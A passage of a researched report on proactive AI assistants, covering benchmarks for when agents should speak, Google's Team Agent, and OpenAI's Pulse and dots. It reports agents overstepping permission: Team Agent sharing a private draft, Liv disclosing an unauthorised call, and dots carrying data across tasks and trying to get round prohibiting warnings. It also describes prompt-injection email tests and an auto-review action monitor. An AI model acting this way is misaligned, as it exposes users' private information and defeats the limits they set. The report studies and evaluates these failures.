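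With some newer models, the controller mainly corrected a tendency to stay silent too often. Claude Opus 4.7's F1 rose from 74% with the benchmark's own prompt to 80% with the controller. The grader rejected about a third of the model's proposals in both cases, but the model's recall rose from 86% to 98%.

Liu and colleagues measured how well the controller ranks events using the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen event that needs help scores higher than a randomly chosen event that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The controller scored 0.738, so it ranks about one in four such pairs in the wrong order. The best language model trained for the same job scored 0.668. The controller was worse at identifying events where the annotators had rejected every proposal, with an AUC of 0.639.

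The controller's threshold was also lenient. It called the language model at about 81% of events, although only about 24% required help. One likely reason is that 88% of the events in its training data were labeled positive. LookOut had a similar problem, with too many scheduling messages in its training data.

It rarely chose silence, but it was usually right when it did. The published figures imply that it stayed silent 44 times when working with GPT-4o, and the grader agreed with 41 of those choices. The grader would have accepted silence at about two thirds of all events, so about 29 of 44 random silences would have been correct.

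An AUC of 0.738 would not be enough for the office worker's agent. If the scores of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width, a gate with this AUC that passes 75% of the good ideas also passes about 41% of the bad ones. The user would see 3 good proposals and nearly 15 bad ones a day, and the net gain would fall from 20 minutes to about 3. The filter in the original example, which passes 10% of the bad ideas, would need an AUC of about 0.92.

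### Remembering a task and knowing when to act

Some proposals are right but too early. Suppose a user asks an agent to share slides once a manager approves them. A later conversation about revisions is relevant to that request, but the agent should still wait for the approval. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PRO-MEMORY, a system that keeps such intentions separate from the decision to act on them.

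PRO-MEMORY stores each unfinished intention with its condition and the messages that support it. When something new happens, it checks whether the condition now holds, and then acts, looks for a missing fact or waits. The system also reviews what the agent is about to do. Once the agent has carried out a one-off task, the system removes the intention so that the agent does not repeat it. The same language model performs all these steps, making each decision separately.

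Bei and colleagues tested PRO-MEMORY on PM-Bench, which covers seven simulated days. The benchmark has a fixed record of which tasks are due when, so grading doesn't require a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an F1 of 52% without a memory system and 76% with PRO-MEMORY. The best competing memory system scored 73%.

On ProactiveBench, the same model without memory was far too quiet, unlike the early models:

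| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proposals accepted | Proposals rejected | Correct silences | Wrong silences | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory system | 8 | 16 | 148 | 61 | 17% |
| PRO-MEMORY | 104 | 67 | 55 | 7 | 74% |

These counts also follow from the published percentages. F1 rose by 57 points, but the share of correct decisions rose only from 67% to 68%. PRO-MEMORY produced many more useful proposals, but also four times as many false alarms. Whether a user would prefer it depends on how much they value each proposal and how much each interruption bothers them, which F1 doesn't measure.

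Part of the improvement may come from learning the grader's preferences. After each session, the agent turned the grader's feedback into advice for later sessions, and the same grader scored those sessions too. Without this feedback, GPT-4o led the best competing system on PM-Bench by only about one point. On ProactiveBench, GPT-4o did almost as well with a simple search of past events (74.9%) as with PRO-MEMORY (75.4%).

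### A simulated user with a phone

The events in ProactiveBench are fixed, so a proposal cannot change what the user does next. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE) has a language model play a user who acts and responds. The simulated user must move through a phone's apps screen by screen, while the assistant can search all of them directly. The 143 tasks include adding soap to a half-finished shopping list after a roommate writes that they have run out.

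The assistant starts in read-only mode. At each turn it either waits or makes a proposal, and it can act only after the simulated user accepts. The same model decides when to speak and what to propose, so the assistant gates itself.

| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
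| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

Claude and Gemini Flash completed the same share of tasks, but Gemini made proposals about one and a half times as often. A capable model can therefore be fairly selective without a separate gate. Making few proposals is not enough, though, because Gemma made them almost as rarely as Claude and the simulated user accepted few of them.

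Most of Gemma's proposals came too early. In 75% of cases, the simulated user looked for more information before accepting or rejecting the proposal. Even with Claude, this happened 18% of the time. It can happen when an assistant has read a whole email and suggests a meeting while the user has seen only the notification. Waiting until the user opens the email would make the same proposal easier to judge.

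### What a score means when a model plays the user

PARE normally uses GPT-5-mini as the simulated user. On a subset of 50 tasks, the researchers tried two other models in that role:

| Assistant | Accepted by GPT-5-mini | Accepted by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accepted by Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 49.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 32.9% | 74.6% |
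| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6% | 23.9% | 76.4% |

An acceptance rate from this test means little unless the reader knows which model played the user. The ranking is more stable. Claude came first whichever of the three models played the user, so its lead does not depend on models favouring their own proposals.

Scores on ProactiveBench vary even more. Qwen3-8B, with no special training, has an F1 of 73% in the PRISM paper and 26% in the paper by Liu and colleagues. The graders were different, and the prompts may have been too, so grading may not explain the whole gap. The gap is larger than any improvement either paper reports for its gate, so comparing scores between papers is unreliable.

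Fu and colleagues checked their three-model panel against seven volunteers, who labelled 229 events. The panel agreed with the volunteers' majority on 89.1% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both the panel and the volunteers gave one answer more often than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. Here it was 0.71, which implies about 62% agreement by chance alone.

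The panel still disagreed with the volunteers on about 25 events, more than the difference in accepted proposals between PRISM and DeepSeek-R1. The panel also included DeepSeek-R1, which might favour its own proposals or those of a model it had taught. But PRISM still scored higher when the volunteers did the grading, with an F1 of 84.9% against 82.1%.

A grader's agreement with human judges shows that it can predict what people think when they read a record of someone's work, but the person doing the work may want something else. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the grader accepted an offer to "review and refine the structure" of a user's notes on brands. The offer was relevant and named the right file, but the user may not have wanted to stop and reorganise it.

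Readers and simulated users also lose nothing when they accept a proposal. A user who spent 1.5 minutes on each of PRISM's 231 proposals would need nearly six hours to deal with them all. The graders gave the last proposal the same attention as the first, and PARE acknowledges that its simulated users do not get tired or differ in how much they trust the assistant. Tests need to last for days to show whether people keep reading.

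## Trust over days and months: Proactivity-Gym and Google's Team Agent

ProactiveBench grades each proposal as if the agent and the user had no history. If the office worker's agent moved a meeting to a better time without asking, a filter that works the same way would count this as a success, even if the worker trusted the agent less afterward. Two studies from September 2026 looked at these longer-term effects, one through a simulation and a survey, the other through a five-month deployment at Google.

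### A week in a simulated life

Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, which has ten scenarios that each last 7 to 10 simulated days. The scenarios cover areas such as research, travel, shopping and personal finance. Each contains 10 to 19 tasks, some of which arise only if the agent or the user took a certain action earlier.

In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should notice that Jordan's laptop also needs a £10 cable. On Tuesday Jordan has 20 minutes free for either a review of the purchase, which must happen before orders close at noon, or a discussion of the warranty, which can wait. If Jordan buys the monitor, the wrong cable arrives. On Sunday the price falls, and Jordan can claim £15 back, but only if Jordan paid for the order on Tuesday.

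Each scenario has three versions of the user. The Reviewer wants to approve every change, the Planner lets the agent save a plan but not buy anything, and the Operator also lets it make the £160 purchase. Fixed rules determine whether the simulated user approves a request, and a language model only phrases the reply, so an agent can't get permission by persuading the model.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and three agent programs: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They ran each combination 90 times with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

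The score for useful work, from 0 to 100, measures whether the agent found the need and produced correct, complete help. It doesn't take permission into account. The timing score is based on one moment in each scenario when two tasks compete. The agent passes only if it takes up the urgent task and explicitly postpones the other.

The researchers measured trust in two ways. *Depth agreement* is the share of tasks in which the agent prepared, suggested or acted as that user wanted. For *judged trust*, two language models read the history and rated how far the user would trust the agent, from 1 to 5. Five of the 23 combinations show the pattern:

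| Model and program | Useful work | Timing | Depth agreement | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62% | 50% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41% | 54% | 4.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 26% | 52% | 3.95 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 7% | 47% | 3.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Claude Code | 24.9 | 0% | 42% | 1.87 |

Claude Opus 5 did far more useful work than the smallest model, but was only 8 to 12 percentage points better at choosing how far to go (depth agreement). Giving GPT-5.6 Sol more time to reason raised its useful work from 50 to 59 but left its depth agreement almost unchanged. Moving Claude Opus 5 from one agent program, Claude Code, to another, OpenClaw, improved its timing by 21 points but reduced its depth agreement by 4.

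Across individual runs, useful work had a correlation of 0.31 with timing and 0.34 with depth agreement, which means (squaring each) that it shares about 10% and 12% of its variation with them. An agent's skill at the work is therefore a poor guide to whether it will pick the right moment or respect the user's wishes.

The timing figure understates the connection. Each run passes or fails, and only about one in ten passed. If useful work follows a bell curve, the correlation could have been at most about 0.6, even if the runs that passed were exactly the best tenth. The test is also strict, because an agent had to postpone the less urgent task explicitly. Agents took up the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%. An agent that left the warranty for Sunday without saying so would fail, though Jordan might not have minded.

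### What the model judges missed

Judged trust correlated strongly with useful work (0.70) but only weakly with depth agreement (0.23). The judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.6 out of 5 for competence, although it went too far or not far enough in nearly half of its tasks. If a designer asks a language model whether the user would trust an agent, the answer may mostly be another rating of the quality of the agent's work.

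Many of these errors were failures to act. When the user had delegated a task, the agents made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%. Depth agreement counts failing to act and acting without permission as the same error. Users may not consider them equivalent, so some of the judges' leniency could have been reasonable.

Oh and colleagues therefore recruited 30 students and professionals, all frequent users of language models, to read 14 scenarios. Four of these were logs of a simulated week in which the agent's work was always correct, but it sometimes asked when it should have acted or acted when it should have asked. The participants imagined being the user and rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 at three points in the week.

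| How the agent behaved | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| As the user wanted, then not | −1.86 |
| Not as the user wanted, twice in a row | −0.44 |
| Not as the user wanted, then as wanted | +1.27 |
| As the user wanted, twice in a row | +0.17 |

Trust fell further after a lapse than it rose after a correction. In the log where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated the last action 4.71 for appropriateness, so they held the earlier bad one against the agent. One participant said the agent would have to behave well "for a long time" to regain trust.

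Overstepping did more damage than excessive caution. In another part of the study, participants chose between an agent that did complete work but ignored the user's instructions about approval, and one that followed the instructions but left something out. When the user required approval, 68% of choices went to the agent that asked first, even though its work was incomplete. When the user had delegated the task, only 15% went to the agent that acted without asking but left something out, and the rest went to the one that did complete work but asked needlessly. However, one participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice more after the user had told it not to.

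As an example with invented numbers, suppose the user has set no rule about small calendar changes, and the agent saves them half a minute by acting without asking. If the user objects, they ignore a quarter of the agent's help for the next ten days. The example filter saves 20 minutes a day, so they lose 50 minutes. The gate should therefore let the agent act without asking only if the chance of an objection is below 1%.

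The survey may have exaggerated the fall in trust. Each page also asked whether the agent had been right to ask or go ahead, which drew attention to the issue, and later pages reminded participants of their previous rating. The agent was also not managing the participants' own calendars. The participants and the model judges rated different logs, so their ratings are not exactly comparable. However, both were given the same five aspects of trust to consider, so the definitions alone don't explain why the models were more lenient.

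*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students and a general-purpose agent, found a similar reaction. The students lost the most trust when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first, which all 20 objected to. They minded much less when the agent identified a file for a higher-stakes task, because they could check the file before using it. The email was both irreversible and sent to another person, so the study can't show how much each mattered.

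### Help that is ready in the morning

Participants in Oh and colleagues' survey also compared immediate help with help that the agent prepared while they slept. Only 27% of responses accepted correct help that competed with the user's current task, while 98% accepted overnight help that needed correcting. Participants were willing to spend about 20 minutes correcting it.

The scenarios explain much of that contrast. In one, immediate help would have used so much of the user's AI allowance that too little remained for a job application due that night, so few people would accept it. In a better test without that conflict, immediate help required only a ten-minute review, and 64% still preferred to have the work done overnight. One participant who disagreed wanted to be available to correct the agent if it went in the wrong direction.

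A filter that scores each proposal once, when it first arises, can easily overlook the option of preparing the idea and showing the result at the start of the next day. The gate should therefore compare that option with showing the idea now. Preparing work first suits drafts and research, which the user can discard, but not emails sent to a client.

### A proactive colleague at Google

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton et al., 2026) studies Team Agent, an experimental assistant that Google deployed to more than 20 of its own teams. Team Agent had its own account and could read and write in a team's chats, documents and bug tracker. Team members could call on it by name, but it also acted unprompted. It produced more than 11,000 responses over five months.

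The researchers interviewed 17 users of Google's Team Agent from 11 teams. Some had used it for five months and others for only a week. One called it a "lifesaver", while others ignored it or had to monitor it.

Users welcomed several of Team Agent's unprompted messages. When a long exchange filled a group chat, it suggested holding a meeting. When two people dominated a channel of 1,500, it asked them to move to a side thread. It also told one employee privately that their work had drifted from the team's plan, and it found a software bug using an approach that a user thought no human would have tried.

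In one of the clearest successes, a technical lead asked Team Agent for a good design document, and it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier but that had since got lost in the chat. The lead approved it. To offer the document without being asked, the agent would have had to guess that the lead had missed it rather than decided against it.

### Unwritten rules

The unfinished poster shows how a relevant, well-timed proposal can still be wrong. An employee had stored a draft poster in the team's shared folder. When a colleague asked about it, the employee said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent, which had access to the file, then posted the link, but the employee did not want anyone to see the poster yet.

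Other mistakes came from misunderstanding how teams work. Team Agent treated differences between versions of a document as contradictions and left a string of comments that took up much of the morning for several developers. It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently without recognising that executives don't usually fix them.

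The same kind of proposal could be welcome or unwelcome. One employee appreciated the suggestion to turn a long exchange into a meeting, but another found such suggestions intrusive during productive debates. Both chats may have had many messages and several points of view. A judge that relies on those signals would give both suggestions the same score.

An interruption is more of a burden when it breaks a social rule, even if the message takes seconds to read. An employee pointed out that if the agent proposes a meeting that neither of two colleagues wants, one has to turn the other down. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of pairs who held discussions with an AI agent, found that people also felt a social obligation to the agent itself. When it was constantly present, they rarely ignored it completely and often invited it to speak after finishing a thought.

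Even an emoji reaction from an agent can do harm. One Google employee said that when Team Agent reacted with an emoji to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it and didn't reply, but the agent wasn't helping either.

In a group, the agent also has to count the time of everyone who receives the message. If a comment on a document takes 1.5 minutes from each of 12 people, it uses 18 minutes, more than the 10 minutes that a good proposal saves in the earlier example. A message that 1,500 people glance at for five seconds uses just over two hours. The benefit can also grow with the size of the group, so a message that quietens two people in a large channel may be worth sending. *When Should AI Chime In?* found in its group chats that good timing for one member may be bad for another.

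A designer can write some of these norms down. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces instructions for an agent to stay silent during casual banter or when somebody has already answered, and not to act as its user's "voice" or "proxy" in a group. Such rules are easy to write and prevent obvious mistakes, but the agent still has to recognise banter. Team Agent took one employee's sarcastic joke literally and privately criticised its tone.

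### How people protected themselves

Some employees began to ignore Team Agent, and one felt they had to watch everything it did. Others moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places it could not read. One thought their team was using the team chat less, and another felt pressure to be "super positive" to avoid a complaint from the agent.

A filter that learns from clicks would miss most of this. People who move to another channel stop rejecting proposals in the old one, so recorded false alarms fall. The agent also loses information it needs to make good proposals. A designer should watch for people muting the agent, restricting its access or leaving shared spaces, and treat these as signs that it is interrupting too much.

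The interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often. The researchers chose participants for their range of opinions and relied on their memories rather than measuring changes in chat use. All the participants worked for one technology company whose staff are unusually willing to try new AI. The interviewers worked there too, but they had no part in building Team Agent and kept the raw interviews from its developers.

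Unlike a personal assistant, Team Agent also took orders from several people. One employee compared it to an intern with nine bosses. A personal agent has only one, but its messages to other people can still conflict with their norms.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, a personal agent that Borges built and added to nine group chats with friends. When a friend suggested lunch one Friday, Liv replied that Borges was free apart from a family call at 11pm. Borges had not authorised it to mention the call. The evidence is limited to Borges's own account and interviews with 12 people in the chats, but it shows that the problem behind the unfinished poster also affects personal agents.

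### Letting an agent earn more freedom

Several Google employees objected to how much freedom Team Agent had from the start. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said. Some teams treated it like a new employee, giving it low-risk tasks in internal chats where they could correct its mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend designing the agent to start with narrow limits and gain freedom as it proves competent.

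A personal agent could start by preparing drafts, then suggest changes, and finally make some changes by itself. It should earn more autonomy separately for each kind of task. Employees found that Team Agent could be excellent at debugging and still get social norms wrong, so its success at one job was little evidence about another.

A run of approvals is weaker evidence than it seems. If a user approves n proposals in a row, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible refusal rate at about 3/n. After 60 approvals, the true rate could still be 5%. To get below the 1% limit in the calendar example, the agent would need about 300 approvals in a row, which would take most of a year at one a day. The user may also have approved some proposals without reading them.

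An approval also shows only that the user accepted the proposal, not that they would have been happy for the agent to act without asking. In the language-class example, the user approved the first review session and still wanted to approve the next one. The agent should therefore use its record to decide when to request more freedom, and let the user decide whether to grant it. After 20 accepted reminders, for instance, it could ask once whether to add similar ones automatically. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) likewise proposes that a person explicitly approve each increase in autonomy and that the organisation record it.

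Permission should also expire. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analysed incidents in which agents kept using permission after the original conditions had changed. In 28 of 44 such cases, the agent used access the user had granted earlier for later activities that the grant didn't cover. A user who lets an agent reschedule meetings during a busy week may not want it to do so a month later.

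People who give an agent more freedom may keep supervising it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. An agent that acts by itself therefore needs to make its work visible and easy to stop.

### Who agreed to hear from it

Team Agent could start private conversations only with people on a list that each team could configure. One employee still complained that nobody on the team had agreed to receive private messages. A team administrator set up the agent, so a member could be on the list without remembering having agreed to it. Each person should be able to decide whether to receive private messages, and the first one could include an easy way to refuse any more.

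People can also agree to an agent's presence without agreeing to let it store what they say. One friend posted a photo of her baby in a chat with Liv and was hurt when it didn't react. She had agreed to Liv's presence, but nobody had explained that Liv could keep information from the photo in a memory that belonged to Borges. Team Agent partly addressed this problem with a tag that people could add to a message or document to stop the agent from reading it.

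People who receive a message also need to know why the agent sent it. Members of Liv's chats could not tell whether Borges had just requested a message, had set up a standing instruction, or knew nothing about it. Borges and Gill want agents to record what prompted each message, where the people affected can read it. Qadri and colleagues recommend visibly marking actions that an AI initiated and making those actions easy to reverse. In the flight example, the client could see that the agent had proposed the new time and that the office worker had approved it.

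Such a label could show the user what prompted the suggestion and include a button to stop similar ones. The button would also give the filter better data, because the user could reject the interruption without rejecting the idea.

### Remembering a refusal

One employee asked Team Agent to respond less often. It answered "Sure", but the employee couldn't tell whether or where it had stored the request. In another team, an engineering lead told the agent in a large channel to stop talking. The agent still sent the lead a private message, asking for such feedback to be given privately in future, which impressed a colleague.

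*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether phone agents hold back after a refusal. The agent receives a record of the user's habits and may act, ask or stay silent. If it asks and the simulated user refuses, ordinary software checks whether it goes ahead. Acting or staying silent at the wrong time accounted for 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on the unprompted tasks. But each test starts afresh, so an agent could pass and still repeat a refused proposal the next day.

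To prevent that, the agent has to store what the user refused, where the refusal applies and how long it lasts. If the user says "Not now" during a presentation, the agent should hold the flight warning until the presentation ends. When the user says "I'll call the client myself", the agent should stop offering to email this client about this flight, but should still warn the user if the airline then cancels it. If the agent can't tell how broad a refusal is, it could apply the refusal to similar proposals for a while and list this rule in its settings, where the user can change it without answering another question.

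## Always-on assistants of 2026: how ChatGPT's dots and their rivals reach the user

Google tested Team Agent on its own staff, but the public can now subscribe to assistants that contact users unprompted. OpenAI released two such assistants, ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025 and dots in September 2026. Pulse collects its suggestions into one set a day, while dots can send messages as they work.

### One set of cards a day

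According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), Pulse does research each night using the user's past chats, stored memories and feedback, and shows what it found on short cards the next day. A card might follow up on a topic the user often discusses or suggest the next step in training for a triathlon. If the user connects Gmail and Google Calendar, ChatGPT might also draft a meeting agenda or remind the user to buy a birthday present. Both connections are off by default.

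With a fixed schedule, the assistant doesn't have to choose a good moment, and the user switches attention only once. In the office example, switching only once more than halved the time spent on proposals. But urgent news has to wait. If the airline's email arrives on Tuesday just after that day's cards, the user isn't warned until Wednesday, one day before the flight. OpenAI was already exploring ways to deliver some items during the day, such as a quick check before a meeting.

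OpenAI promises a new set of cards every day, but doesn't explain how ChatGPT scores possible topics or whether it would ever show nothing. The only check it describes before delivery is for harmful content. A digest that always appears will contain only weak ideas on days when there are no good ones. If good ideas turn up at random and average one a day, that will happen on about 37% of days.

Users can press "curate" to request topics for later editions, rate cards with a thumbs up or down, and view or delete their past feedback. OpenAI tried Pulse with college students, and many began to find it useful only once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. Past chats alone seem to have been a poor guide to what those students wanted. Their requests also meant that less of what Pulse sent them was unsolicited.

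Some of the best Pulse cards offer information the user wouldn't think to request. One student, Isaac Seiler, had been planning time off around a grant period in Taiwan, and Pulse suggested timing the trips to the dates when train tickets go on sale. Seiler said they would never have looked for that information. OpenAI chose this example for its launch, so it doesn't show how common such good cards are. OpenAI warns that Pulse may offer tips for a project the user has already finished.

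Each card is available for one day unless the user saves it or asks a follow-up question. This prevents a backlog, but a card that expires unopened is hard to interpret, because the user may not have wanted it or may have been busy that day.

### What dots do between conversations

A dot is an agent in ChatGPT that has its own cloud computer and web browser. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI first offered dots on its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, and extended them to the $20 Plus plan on 2 December, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

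Some of a dot's messages come from work the user has assigned, and others from work nobody assigned. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a standing instruction to watch the user's internet bill, which could lead the dot to report a price rise and look for a better deal. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of unassigned "proactive research", in which a dot reads the connected apps in the background and looks for ways to help. Dots also run scheduled checks between conversations, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026).

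During this research a dot has read-only tools, so it can look for a problem in the user's mail without sending or deleting anything. One early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once the tester approved. Finished work like this is more useful than a reminder and takes little longer to read. In a similar example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request after the user approves.

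A dot with read-only access cannot change the user's files or emails, but it can still distract the user with a suggestion about every email.

### A check on actions, not on messages

OpenAI uses a second model to check some of a dot's actions before they run. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model that powered dots at launch, calls this check auto-review. If the second model classifies an action as unsafe, it blocks the action and tells the dot not to try anything similar.

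To test auto-review, OpenAI took records from its employees' dots and edited them so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the words that had authorised it. It made 30 such cases for each of six kinds of problem: disclosing private data, destroying things, spending money, misusing access, sending unauthorised messages, and misreading whether the user had agreed. The judge did slightly worse on the last kind. Claude Code's judge has the same weakness, and in both products the difficulty is working out what the user meant.

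"Unauthorised messages" here means content that a dot sends or publishes beyond the user's instructions. The system card's section on dots doesn't describe any check on whether a message to the user is worth reading. A useless suggestion doesn't disclose secrets or spend money, so there is no reason for auto-review to stop it.

In the closest test in the system card, OpenAI gave dots misleading notifications that encouraged them to draw unsupported conclusions or take inappropriate actions, and found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks. With that many tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The test covers whether a dot checks the evidence and stays within its permissions, but not whether its suggestions are wanted or well timed.

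Caution can also lead to more messages. In another test, OpenAI sent dots batches of 500 emails, a third of which tried to trick the dot into harmful acts such as revealing private information or diverting payments. None of the attempts succeeded in 100 runs. In the records OpenAI inspected, dots commonly withheld the risky action and notified or asked the user. That is sensible for one suspicious email, but a person who receives ten a day may not want ten questions. A dot could list most of the suspicious emails and interrupt the user only for those that need a decision.

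Long use creates a different problem, because the limits on one task may not apply to the next. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs included a moderate overstep, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten in between, 19.7% did. OpenAI found no severe breaches. The rates in ordinary use may be lower because the tasks targeted this weakness, but a personal assistant will also handle far more than a dozen tasks.

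Dots did better when someone stated the change, responding correctly in all 17 cases where a permission explicitly changed partway through a task. However, in 15% to 17% of runs in a separate test, the underlying model tried to get round a warning that prohibited an action. A clear instruction therefore helps, but an enforced block is safer for anything that matters.

### What the user can control

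OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what a dot may do on its own and can review its work, give feedback or pause it at any time. They can also write Custom Rules, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists among its rules for taking action. The December update added a view of background work. According to oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese news report, the view shows what a dot is doing and watching, and users can delete tasks there. Someone tired of hearing about apartments can therefore stop that search and keep the flight warnings.

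The update also lets dots sign in to websites with the user's approval. Each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for US subscribers, needs a new approval. These rules limit the damage from mistakes, but one errand may now produce several requests. To claim the refund on the television, for example, a dot might ask to sign in to the shop's website and then ask again before submitting the claim. If the dot gathered the facts first and presented both steps together, the user could judge the whole errand at once.

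Text messages are the most intrusive channel. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a test that began on 28 October for Pro subscribers in the US, who can opt to text with their dot. The dot also texts first, with updates that "may be relevant". That is a low standard, since almost anything in a person's inbox may be relevant. Under LookOut's rule, an update's benefit would also have to outweigh the interruption. The notes mention neither a daily limit nor quiet hours. Users can mute the conversation on their phone, but that would also silence an urgent warning. On 2 December texting was still limited to eligible Pro users.

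OpenAI says in *dots のご紹介* (2026), its Japanese launch page, that dots learn continuously from feedback and come to know the user's preferences, way of thinking and standards. Text messages and the app share the same memory, so a refusal sent by text can also affect what the dot does elsewhere. A reply such as "stop telling me about sales" is much clearer feedback than an ignored notification.

| | Pulse at launch | Dots |
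|---|---|---|
| What leads to a message | Nightly research | Assigned tasks, scheduled checks and background research |
| When it arrives | Once a day | As the dot works |
| Checks OpenAI describes | Harmful content | Safety of certain actions |
| What users control | Topics and connected apps | Permitted actions, rules, tasks, texting and pausing |
| Feedback | Requests and thumbs up or down | Comments and changes of direction |

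### A sceptic's notifications

In *Dots opens up*, the technology reporter Ortiz (2026) describes having been one of the biggest sceptics of proactive agents and having rarely found a helpful use for one. After setting up a dot on a phone, Ortiz began to receive notifications without giving it further instructions, and was "honestly amazed" by what it had noticed.

This is evidence that a dot can find useful things from connected information alone, without the guidance that Pulse's student testers needed. But Ortiz does not describe the individual notifications or count the unwanted ones. Ortiz's account is also an early impression, which is a poor test of approval fatigue.

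Forlini describes Meta's Muse, a competitor to dots, as popular and names a similar assistant from a startup called Instinct, but does not explain how any of the three decides when to contact its user. Companies can easily demonstrate an assistant booking a class or canceling a subscription, but customers choosing between products can't see it withhold a bad suggestion, so companies have less reason to compete on that ability.

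### Who gains when the assistant speaks

A provider may want a lower threshold for showing proposals than the user does. In the office example, a good proposal saves 10 minutes and each interruption takes 1.5, so a proposal is worth showing if its chance of being good is above 15%. Suppose the provider also gains from every message, because messages lead people to open the app more often, and they then see more advertising or are more likely to keep subscribing. If the provider treats that gain as worth one minute of the user's time, its threshold falls to 5%. A proposal with a 10% chance of being good would then reach the user, who would lose half a minute on average.

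A commission on purchases would have a different effect, because it would favour some proposals over others. Suppose a user's headphones break. The assistant could mention that they are still under warranty, which would be worth 10 minutes to the user, or offer to buy a new pair, which would be worth 8. If the user has a 30% chance of wanting either, the average gain is 1.5 minutes for the warranty reminder and 0.9 for the purchase, after subtracting 1.5 minutes for the interruption. But if the provider adds a commission worth 5 minutes to each completed purchase, the purchase scores 2.4 and ranks first.

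Asking for approval before each purchase does not correct this. The user can refuse the headphones, but may never learn about the warranty.

Some signs suggest that OpenAI wants to avoid designing for engagement. It says that Pulse is meant to work for people, "not to keep you scrolling", and its sample closing message begins "That's all for today". Several of its examples for dots save the user money, such as catching a higher internet bill. Dots are also available only on plans more expensive than Free and Go. In January 2026, Subscription Insider's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Go Globally and Plans U.S. Ad Tests in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI would test labelled advertisements on those two plans but not on the more expensive ones. If that policy still holds, OpenAI earns nothing from advertising when a dot sends a message.

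Providers also risk losing subscribers when they send unwanted messages. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. If an unwanted message raised the chance of cancelling by one in a thousand, OpenAI would lose an average of 24 cents a year, which could easily exceed what it gains from another visit to the app. But OpenAI loses no subscription revenue if the user mutes the dot and keeps paying.

Computing costs also discourage excess, at least for now. In November Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, called the capabilities behind dots "compute-heavy". When subscribers pay a flat fee, OpenAI saves money if dots look for fewer ideas. This could make an assistant too quiet, since users will not notice the help it never looked for. But sending an idea takes almost no computing power once a dot has found it, so the expense limits research more than messages. The expense is also falling.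 OpenAI told reporters that its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on more challenging everyday tasks. At that rate, a dot could do about seven times as much research for the same money, and it would need a stricter filter unless good ideas also became more common.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI is seeking engagement. Pulse's sample closing message goes on to list tomorrow's topics and ask what else the user would like to see. Its cards expire, which gives users a reason to open the app every day. OpenAI hoped to offer Pulse to everyone, which would include people on plans with advertising. The redesigned mobile app puts dots in its main row of tabs, and Ortiz interprets the free trial for businesses as an attempt to get them "hooked". Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and is struggling to raise money,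 so it has strong reasons to look for new revenue.

The question may be harder for Meta because it earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, although that alone does not show that Muse favours advertisers. Outside providers also have something to gain, since research from October 2026 showed that their content can steer what a proactive agent recommends.

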